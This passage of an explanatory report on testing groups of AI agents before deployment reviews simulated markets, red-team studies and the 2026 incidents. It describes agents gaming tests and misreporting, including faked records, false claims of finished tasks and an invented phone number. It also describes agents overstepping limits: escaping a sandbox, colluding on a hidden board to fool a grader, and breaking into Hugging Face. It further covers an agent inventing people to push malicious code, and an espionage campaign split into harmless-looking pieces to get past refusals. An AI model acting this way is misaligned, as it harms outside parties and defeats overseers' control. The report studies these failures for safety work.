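Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and the value is twice the average price of the items. A customer who pays the average price of $10 for the right meal gains $10. If the customer also required live music and the restaurant has none, they lose $10.

Agents that received only the three best matches did well, and those built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. With an ordinary search, raising the number of results from three to 100 cut that gain by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents built on every model favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Some restaurants used fake awards or false warnings about their rivals, which easily misled GPT-4o but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

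The agents in this simulated market don't learn from experience. Real restaurants would soon notice that the fastest reply wins and might invest in speed instead of better food, so the simulation probably understates the harm from rewarding fast replies. But it may overstate the harm from more choice, because Bansal and colleagues suspect that their design contributed to it. All the models they tested are now at least a year old, and newer ones may wait for more replies before choosing.

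### Real goods and real attackers

Anthropic's office market ran for a week with real people and more than 500 real items. Some of the results would have been hard to invent. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house.

The employees expected to exchange real goods, so they had reason to take the instructions they gave their agents seriously, and Anthropic then used the same instructions in all four runs. Other testers could copy this method to get realistic instructions for many simulated runs while carrying out only one real run. But the method can't show whether real stakes change how the agents behave, because the agents apparently had nothing to indicate which run was real.

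The participants in Anthropic's market were volunteers who would have to face each other at work, and one asked Claude to be nice because he was dealing with colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive, and expects that agents working for companies might have very different incentives. The results therefore probably understate how much agents would exploit one another. One finding has held up so far, in a later book market where telling an agent to bargain hard again made no significant difference, while using a stronger model did. But those participants were also Anthropic employees, so it is unclear whether the finding would hold among strangers.

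*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 experiment that focused on strangers' behaviour. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to six agents and tried to break them. The agents were set up with OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents on one's own machines. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a long-term memory, an email account and control of its own isolated virtual machine.

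Researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher asked an agent she didn't own to keep a secret and later to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she confirmed the request twice, it reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail. Agents also passed unsafe practices on to one another, and some reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't.

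Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, for which one example is enough, not to measure how often they happen. Their setup would exaggerate any failure rate because they gave the agents unrestricted access to their machines and ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people away from them. Each agent also had three experts trying to break it, which most agents don't. But the agents rarely did anything without a person prompting them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would treat one another if left alone.

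### Moltbook and the people behind it

No experimenter controls Moltbook, the message board for agents that opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's homepage, which claimed more than 2.8 million agents. That figure is hard to interpret. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind an earlier total of 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's access key could also post in its name.

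Li tried to separate the agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, usually four hours or more, and decide whether to post. Li therefore took regular timing as a sign that an agent was acting alone, and measured it with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV well above 1.

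Li could analyze only accounts with at least five posts, which excluded 82% of the 55,932 accounts. Over fourteen days, 15.3% of the remaining accounts had a CoV below 0.5, which he counted as autonomous, and 54.8% had a CoV above 1, which he counted as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. In total, 1,510 accounts clearly looked autonomous.

Li's method probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and each time posts with probability *q*, independently of what it did before. Its CoV is then

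CoV = √(1 − *q*)

An agent's CoV falls below 0.5 only if it posts more than 75% of the times it wakes. An agent that posts a quarter of those times has a CoV of about 0.87 and is classed as unclear, even if no person ever prompts it.

Li's best evidence comes from a 44-hour outage, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits his interpretation that owners were dictating those accounts' posts, but the accounts that returned early may only have had more attentive owners.

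Even so, Moltbook's most famous episodes are poor evidence of what agents do on their own. Li traced six of them, including a new religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none had clearly started with an autonomous account. Four closely coordinated accounts had at one stage produced about a third of all comments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, also cautions that some of the content may come from people or simple bots.

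Whether a human wrote a post matters much less when the question is what agents will encounter on an open site. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and found that 18.28% were toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were classified as "manipulative", a category the researchers admit may be too broad. Only 1.48% of all posts were explicitly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or get agents to run harmful commands. 10a Labs points out that such a post is dangerous to an agent that reads it whether a person or another agent wrote it. But these counts don't measure how many agents obeyed the posts.

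Moltbook is realistic in that people will also post through agents on other open sites, but researchers can't tell what caused what there. They could partly avoid this by sending in their own agents, as in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), where the researchers wrote the agents' instructions. They would then know what those agents had been told, but not who was replying to them.

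### Testing in the open world

Some researchers want to do more testing in real settings. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose giving agents a few long, messy tasks, usually outside a sandbox. People may help when an agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. The researchers read the records closely to learn what the agent did and why, instead of calculating a score over hundreds of tasks.

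In the first trial, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to publish a simple iPhone app. It wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only one of those was because of the agent's mistake: it had lost track of its login details. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent handed the checking to subagents without being asked, and its running costs fell from $35 an hour to $3.

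Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they were testing it, partly because a capable model would probably find out anyway. They argue that this matters little in a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. It matters more in a test of honesty. The agent knew it would be judged on how much avoidable help it needed, and when Apple asked for a phone number, it made one up. The researchers suspect that their instructions may have encouraged this, so knowing about a test can make behaviour worse as well as better.

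Open-world evaluations are hard to reproduce. Apple's reviewers and rules may be different next month, and the agent may find last year's solution online. Two runs of one agent may also differ more than two different agents do, so a few runs aren't enough to rank agents. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits because they mainly want early warning of what agents can do, and a single success provides that.

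One harmful run proves that the harm is possible, but one harmless run is very weak evidence of safety. Repeating the test may not be acceptable, because it also burdens people outside the experiment. In AI Village, the public experiment in which o3 invented its list of contacts, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Testing a thousand agents on the internet without restrictions would be hard to distinguish from deploying them.

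### Predictions that somebody checked

The most direct way to find out whether a sandbox predicts real use is to write down the predictions, release the system and compare. OpenAI has done this for single models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and replaced its last reply with one written by the new model. They counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After GPT-5.4 came out, they made the same count in real conversations with it.

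Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst prediction was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2.

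Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as in how the tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using real conversations also largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5 models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in ordinary use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

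In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of a customer-service agent used in Brazil by the bank Nubank. The scores were highly correlated, but four versions is a small sample, and a random guess would rank them correctly one time in 24. Their live trials are more convincing. They tested 29 configurations of openly available models in over 16,000 simulated conversations, then chose one and tested it on real customers. The share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator, but they measured this gain among real customers.

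Both studies cover one agent that deals with people. No published study seems to have predicted how a population of agents would behave in deployment and then checked the prediction. OpenAI's method wouldn't extend easily to populations, because it replaces a single reply and stops there, while in a market one different reply changes what every other agent does next.

*MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) recommends four stages for checking software that routes agents' work: replaying old records, running the new system without carrying out its decisions, letting it handle low-risk tasks, and running a randomised comparison. The first two stages would be much less useful for testing a market, because nobody responds to an offer that an agent never sends, so a market test would have to rely mainly on the last two.

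Suppose an operator plans to admit purchasing agents to 40 separate local markets. Before admitting them, it simulates the markets with the mix of agents it expects and publishes its predictions. It might predict that price cartels will form in 20% of the markets, or eight of them. If the simulation is right, the number will be between 3 and 13 about 97% of the time, so a result outside that range would count against it. The operator should also record what it would have guessed without a simulation, for example that cartels would be as common as among human buyers. OpenAI's results suggest that such simple guesses can be hard to beat.

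If the prediction fails, the operator can run the simulation again with the agents that actually took part. If the new prediction is correct, the operator had expected the wrong mix of agents. If it is still wrong, the simulated market itself differs from the real one in a way that matters. The operator could also introduce a new rule in 20 of the markets, chosen at random, and check whether the simulation predicted its effect. ARIA's Arena, where agents are due to sell real products from early 2027, might be a good place to try this on a small scale.

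### Realistic or safe

The strongest objection to sandbox testing is that no sandbox can be both realistic and safe, because whatever makes a test realistic also gives agents a way to do harm. Some tests in 2026 did reach real systems.

Engineers have the same problem with ordinary software. *FIRE* (2026) describes a platform that tests new code on realistic traffic, so the effects can extend beyond the system under test. The platform isolates some connections, monitors others and limits which machines the test traffic can reach. That works for machines whose connections the engineers know, but an agent that can send email could affect anyone who reads its messages.

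Sandbox tests can rule out flawed designs, even though they can't certify that a population of agents will be safe once deployed. According to *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), Meta tests changes on machines that cannot perfectly match real conditions before releasing them in stages, because these tests find obvious defects with little effort.

Suppose an operator has ten designs for a market, four of which are safe. A sandbox test rejects five of the six unsafe designs and mistakenly rejects one of the safe ones, leaving three safe designs and one unsafe one. The operator's chance of picking a safe design has risen from 40% to 75%, a worthwhile improvement that still doesn't guarantee a safe choice.

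To rule out a design fairly, the tester has to know which way the sandbox is biased. Microsoft's simulated market gives a good reason to reject any design that lets these agents accept offers as they arrive, since real businesses would probably exploit this more than the simulated ones did. The operator could hold all offers until a deadline and test that rule in the same simulation. *Agents of Chaos* gives good reason not to let strangers talk to agents that have unrestricted access to the machines they run on. It doesn't rule out OpenClaw with the recommended precautions, because the researchers tested it without them.

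Testers also don't need to reproduce every realistic condition in a single test. A simulation can include large numbers of agents, an office market can include real people with real wishes, and an isolated laboratory can include determined attackers, each with limited danger to outsiders. A design might still pass all three tests and then fail when large numbers of agents, real customers and attackers are combined. The operator could discover that only by opening a small part of the real market.

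## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 say about testing

Twice in July 2026, agents acted against real people and companies during a safety test, although nobody had planned to give them access to a market or anything else outside the test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing targeted people who work on open-source software. In 2025, a hacking group had already used a team of agents for espionage. The three cases help show which tests might have revealed such behaviour earlier, and whether anyone would have acted on the results.

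### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Starting on 7 July, it launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them apart. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages.

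Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents then turned the notes into a message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Within hours they had worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed a grader would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds worked together on ways to fool the grader, and one agent with a large budget gave out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such grader, and the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

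A single-agent test with an impossible task and plenty of time could have revealed part of this. On 8 May, under those conditions, a lone agent in training couldn't open some files that its task required and tried to break into the package store to reach the internet. OpenAI didn't build a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task until after the incident.

Testing one agent alone could not have shown how the agents divided labour, or that some were willing to ruin their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. A tester could have written a fake message board, much as Anthropic's experiment used scripted scouts, to see whether an agent would join in, but that would not have shown what hundreds of agents could build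 together.

A test with a small group of agents might also have missed the behaviour. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them, and a random group of six would include none of them about 69% of the time. Harder tasks would have made the behaviour more likely to appear. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

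OpenAI had in effect been running a large group test for two months, and it produced several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI describes no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw the notes and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the package store and scanned the network | Responders traced an alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
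| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the notes |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | OpenAI had resumed its tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on the 13th |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated an alert and found the link to Hugging Face |

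Hugging Face stopped the intruders a week before OpenAI found out whose agents they were. When the tests resumed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board. A better test would not have helped much, because the people who could stop it weren't hearing about the results.

### Separate runs that met on the internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve hacking challenges in simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer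 to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI set up each run for one agent, so single-agent testing did reveal this behaviour. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the Mythos 5 rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one such action.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the accounts and used them. A tester who treats such runs as separate trials will be overconfident in the results. A tester could look for this kind of cooperation in advance with only two agents, by running one, leaving everything it created in place, and seeing what the second does with it.

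AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

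### A campaign divided among agents

The espionage campaign is the only one of the three in which people wanted the agents to do harm. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The attackers persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive work for a security firm. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in its summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, which targeted about 30 companies and government agencies. Anderson explains that the attackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents then carried out.

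Anthropic had tested for hacking ability before the espionage campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) mentions systematic evaluations in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. Such tests can show that a model is able to help with an attack. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is less useful in a case like this, because each agent saw only a small piece of the request.

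A group test could have come much closer. The tester would give one agent a harmful task, let it assign pieces to others, and count how often the group finished something that a single agent would refuse. Hammond and colleagues had warned of this risk months before Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, when it was already under way. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that a monitor can miss divided attacks if it checks each agent's record separately, so it would have to read the records together.

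### Large groups before any release

OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. A rule requiring testing before release would therefore not have applied to it, even though OpenAI was already running it in far larger groups than most customers could afford.

These groups are useful to the laboratories. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, had no evidence that the problem required so many. The company hadn't tried it with 1,000 agents because such runs are very expensive. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. A group of 100 did far better than smaller groups in two hours, but groups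 of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time.

Speed alone may justify the cost of running many agents. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, uses a measure from economics in which *n* agents work *n*^*λ* times as fast as one, and estimates that *λ* is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. A thousand agents would then work between 32 and 126 times as fast as one. A company that wants to build its next model quickly has good reason to pay for this speed, so it may run large groups long before its customers do.

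Agents can therefore run at scale before they are deployed. Thousands of agents inside a laboratory share software and networks, and Hugging Face has already had to deal with the consequences. It would make sense to treat the launch of such a group as a deployment. The laboratory could start with ten agents, then run 100 and then 1,000, reading their messages before each increase.

This is also an opportunity for people who want to test agents before deployment, because one company owns all the agents and can record what they do. But someone still has to make sense of the records. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of AI processing in six days at OpenAI, more than a Tier 1 grant in the June funding call would pay for an entire project.

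### Why so many agents joined in

One suspected cause is that OpenAI trains its models to work for other agents. In this training, a model can launch subagents, give them tasks and exchange messages with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes that this taught the models that working with other agents is useful, and that they then began to do it through improvised channels. In one training run for the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

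Anderson would find this explanation less worrying than one in which agents learn to recruit others as a general strategy for getting what they want. A developer could change the training with the official tool, whereas a general strategy might emerge from almost any hard task. The AISI case, in which Mythos 5 agents also cooperated without permission, can't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic may train its models in a similar way. Anderson thinks it probably does, but he has no confirmation.

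Missing safeguards are another possible cause. OpenAI ran the models without the filters, standard instructions and automatic reviewer that it uses in its products. It had also monitored models' written reasoning much less in research runs than in the coding agents its staff used. The limited monitoring helps explain why the attack lasted so long, but not why agents started it.

The missing instructions and weaker refusals might explain that. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. But a hundredth of 1,200 agents is still 12, and only one agent was needed to start the message board. In an open population, each owner also chooses their agent's instructions.

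Agents may also have influenced one another. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. One recognised that it was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents could also restrain one another. When one asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

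However, that 90% isn't a fair estimate of how ordinary agents would respond to such a board. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues also had a language model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, and only 21 as mentioning helping other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, but the labels suggest that most of the agents also had reasons of their own.

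An experiment could separate some of these causes. A tester could give agents the same impossible task and show them an empty message board, one with harmless messages, or one with messages urging them to attack a simulated company. The tester could repeat this with and without OpenAI's product instructions, and with models that had and hadn't learned to work with subagents, for a total of 12 combinations. The experiment would have to use other models, because OpenAI has cut off access to the one behind most of the attack.

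### What the investigators could not settle

The agreement between OpenAI and the investigators did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. METR wants broader investigations, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

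The records also have gaps. Nearly all the records Wijk and colleagues read came from agents that had used the message board, so they can't be used to compare those agents with the ones that hadn't. In about 7% of the records they read, agents had faked some of the recorded actions while experimenting with ways to fool the grader. The investigators noticed only small and obvious fakes, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents built on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately.

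AISI doesn't know how often its agents would behave this way in other conditions, or when they understood that they were dealing with real people. The Mythos 5 agent might behave better in a real market if it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, but testers have much more reason to worry if it knew he was real.

### Whether ordinary security would have been enough

Some people see these incidents mainly as security failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Many of OpenAI's research runs had also shared one set of login details. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and mistakes in some of its instructions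 made the agents think no permitted solution existed.

This reading is probably right about the harm to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and not resumed it before understanding the message board, the July attack would probably not have happened. OpenAI also claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

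But security alone doesn't explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI repaired the package store on 6 July, but agents reached the internet again two days later and went on to exploit flaws that nobody had known about. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended. The security explanation fits the espionage campaign least well, because the attackers were using Claude as customers and didn't need an agent to escape from anywhere.

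Stronger isolation may be enough for a laboratory that can also switch its agents off. In an open market, agents need access to the internet and to one another to do their jobs, so their owners can't rely on isolation, and how the agents use that access matters much more.

Even inside a laboratory, engineers need to test agents in groups to know whether they are isolated from one another. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated, but they could reach one another through a service they all used. A tester could ask one set of agents to leave messages wherever they can, then check whether a second set finds the messages.

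## Whether there is time before deployment spreads

A laboratory can run such a test at any time, because it owns all the agents. Researchers who want to study agents with many owners have a deadline, since their results will be much less useful once companies and customers depend on those agents. Heaven reported in June 2026 that Rohin Shah estimated it would be a few more months before there were enough agents in the economy to worry about.

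Those months have passed. Shah didn't say how many agents would be enough, so nobody can say exactly whether he was right. The attack on Hugging Face came only a month later, but the agents involved all worked for one laboratory and had not spread through the economy. Checking his estimate fairly requires knowing how many firms use agents, how many agents there are, and how often agents with different owners interact.

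### Firms that use agents

Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* reports that in McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" could describe a bank with thousands of agents or a firm extending one customer-service agent to a second office, and the figures don't show whether any of these agents interact with other companies' agents.

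In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, only about 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, while 43% were expanding their use and 42% were testing a small number. Companies mostly expand in repetitive, low-risk work such as customer support and software development. The 15% is about 75 executives who have something like a population of agents, and most of those populations are probably teams that a single company controls.

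Surveys of general AI use are a poorer guide. Fullstory notes that the United States Census Bureau's survey shows the highest rates of use among the largest firms. An official quoted in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) puts AI adoption above 30% among Chinese manufacturers over a certain size. A factory that uses AI to spot flaws in plastic film counts towards that figure as much as one whose agents negotiate with suppliers.

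### Counting agents

China had 4.95 million active agents in 2026, according to CCTV Finance's *今年活跃智能体已达495万个！我国工业互联网体系化发展领跑全球* (2026). People's Daily Online's *AIエージェント495万超が稼働中 AIが自ら仕事をこなす時代に* (2026) gives examples. In more than 110 metro stations in Guangzhou, agents compare equipment data with video to judge whether something has broken. More than 10,000 engineers abroad consult an agent about repairing machinery, and pupils at a secondary school use one to turn Tang poems into pictures. In all these examples, the agents work with people or equipment, not with other people's agents.

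The 4.95 million may not be a count at all. In March the market research firm IDC forecast that the number of agents at Chinese companies would grow by more than 135% a year and pass 350 million by 2031, as Yicai Global's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports* relates. Working backwards gives the number that IDC must have assumed for 2026:

350 million / 2.35⁵ ≈ 4.9 million

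This is so close to the figure from December that both may come from the same estimate.

Worldwide forecasts differ even more. IDC (2025) expects more than a billion active agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, which implies about 25 million in 2025 and a doubling every nine months. The Chinese company Baidu has proposed "daily active agents" as the standard measure and expects the world total to pass 10 billion, according to OhmyNews' *AI 에이전트가 치킨 주문하고 재테크까지*. The two companies probably define "agent" differently. IDC includes agents built into other software, so a software company could add a million to the total with one update.

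A count of agents in use could also miss the largest groups. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. They ran for only a few days and had no customers.

### How often agents of different owners meet

For many of the risks, the number of agents matters less than how often agents of different owners deal with each other. If there are *N* agents, each takes *a* actions a day, and a share *s* of those actions involves an agent with a different owner, the number of such actions per day is

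*V* = *Nas*

A company whose thousand agents talk only to one another adds nothing to *V*. IDC expects agents to take 217 billion actions a day in 2029, or about 217 per agent. If 1% of those actions involve another owner's agent, *V* is about 2.2 billion a day; if 0.01% do, it is about 22 million. The forecast doesn't include this share, *s*, and nobody seems to have published a measured value.

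(Even the number of actions is doubtful. IDC expects the agents to use 3.7 trillion tokens a day, which is only 17 tokens per action. An agent needs more than that to read a short email, so either most of the actions are very simple or the two figures don't fit together.)

Payments between agents would be a better measure than the number of agents, because a payment usually goes to a different owner, but there seems to be no public total. The number of companies that have adopted a shared protocol such as Agent2Agent is less informative, since a company can use the protocol only among its own agents. None of these measures would show how many contacts each agent has, which mattered more than the number of agents in the earlier example of faked results.

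*s* appears to be rising. OhmyNews reports that Alibaba has opened its Qwen app to other companies' agents, and that KFC, Luckin Coffee and China Eastern Airlines already run their own agents there. A customer can ask Qwen to order chicken from the nearest KFC, and it finds the restaurant, places the order and pays. Alibaba could presumably count these orders and publish the total with little effort.

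The number could also jump. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president, thinks OpenClaw was too complicated to bring agents to most people, according to Inc. Russia. But in September Alibaba launched a system that lets phone makers build agents into their phones, and Global Times reports that the phone maker OPPO is working with Alibaba on personal agents. If a software update gave agents to ten million people, and each agent bought one thing a day from a shop's agent, *V* would rise by ten million almost overnight. An operator who hoped to expand a market in small steps and watch for warning signs would not be able to.

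Shah's forecast was probably about right for agents inside large companies, but too early for markets where agents with different owners interact. That leaves some time, but it is hard to know how much without a measure of *s*. Anthropic warned in August that interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make interactions between agents go well.

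### When the research will arrive

The funders of the $10 million call promised decisions in autumn, but as of late October the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog had no post about the awards, and no announcement seems to have appeared elsewhere. If the projects start around the end of 2026, the one-year projects will finish in late 2027 and the two-year ones in late 2028.

Some projects may start later because a university outside the United States may first need a check of its charitable status, which can take up to 90 days, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's rules for applicants. But a team with a two-year project funded by Schmidt Sciences has good reason to have something to show after the first year, because Schmidt Sciences pays for one year at a time and decides on the next partly by looking at progress.

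Meanwhile, the agents will change. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to the length of task a model can do, which has recently been doubling about every four months, and to IDC's forecast of the number of agents.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task a model can do | 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
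| Active agents worldwide | 9 months | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |

If a team starts with agents that can do one hour of human work, it will face agents that can do eight hours after one year and 64 hours after two. Either trend may slow, and longer tasks don't by themselves make agents treat each other worse. But an agent that works on its own for a week will interact with more agents than one that works for an hour, and slow problems like the $9,999 orders will have longer to develop.

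### Results that outlast a model

A score describes the particular agents tested, so it goes out of date as they are replaced. Anthropic's strongest model in December 2025 was Opus 4.5. By September 2026 the company had released Opus 5.5, with four other Opus models in between. At that pace, one developer would release about 13 new models during a two-year project. Safeguards based on the older Claude models' results in the conflicting-orders test would have been designed for the wrong behaviour in Mythos 5, which nearly always reached a truce.

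The test itself is still useful because a tester can run it again with any model. Measures such as the correlation between two agents' failures also remain useful, as do rules that don't depend on the agents' skill, such as holding a buyer's money until the goods arrive.

Melting Pot, a set of tests for groups of learning agents, is an example of a longer-lasting method. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid $134,175 for a contest that reused it at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. The organisers had to write new scenarios, which required agents to bargain, coordinate and keep commitments with unfamiliar partners, but they didn't have to build the test suite from scratch. The contest drew 672 entries from 117 teams. Even good methods become less useful over time, though, because models may come to recognise a well-known test or pass it so easily that it no longer separates the safe ones from the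 rest.

A comparison between market rules can stay valid after the scores behind it go out of date. Suppose cartels form in 40% of simulated markets under one rule and 20% under another, and that with the next model the figures are 10% and 5%. The second rule still halves the share of markets where cartels form. If the ranking also holds for a third and fourth model, an operator has fair reason to rely on it for the fifth. A team can check this with little extra work by keeping its old test environments and running each new model through them, so it makes sense for funders to pay for maintaining those environments as well as for new experiments.

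### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, change has become slow and expensive. He recalled that an early British Royal Commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

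One cause of the later difficulty is what he called entrenchment, in which other technologies adjust to the new one. Oil companies could not simply take the lead out of petrol once manufacturers had built engines that needed it. Shops could come to depend on AI purchasing agents in the same way if they dismissed their human buyers and their suppliers stopped taking orders by phone.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker for AI agents than it was for cars. A tester can run a thousand agents together before any customer does, which was impossible with a city's worth of cars in the 1900s. Small tests have already revealed cartels and sabotage that would have been hard to foresee by reasoning alone. The second half may be harder for agents, because software spreads much faster than cars did. *Who's counting the agent army?* (Wong, 2026) argues that the number of agents is already growing faster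 than the controls to manage them.

Since nobody can foresee everything, Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong, and actively looking for signs of error. The dilemma is only a tendency, as governments did eventually remove lead from petrol, although it took decades.

### How to gain time

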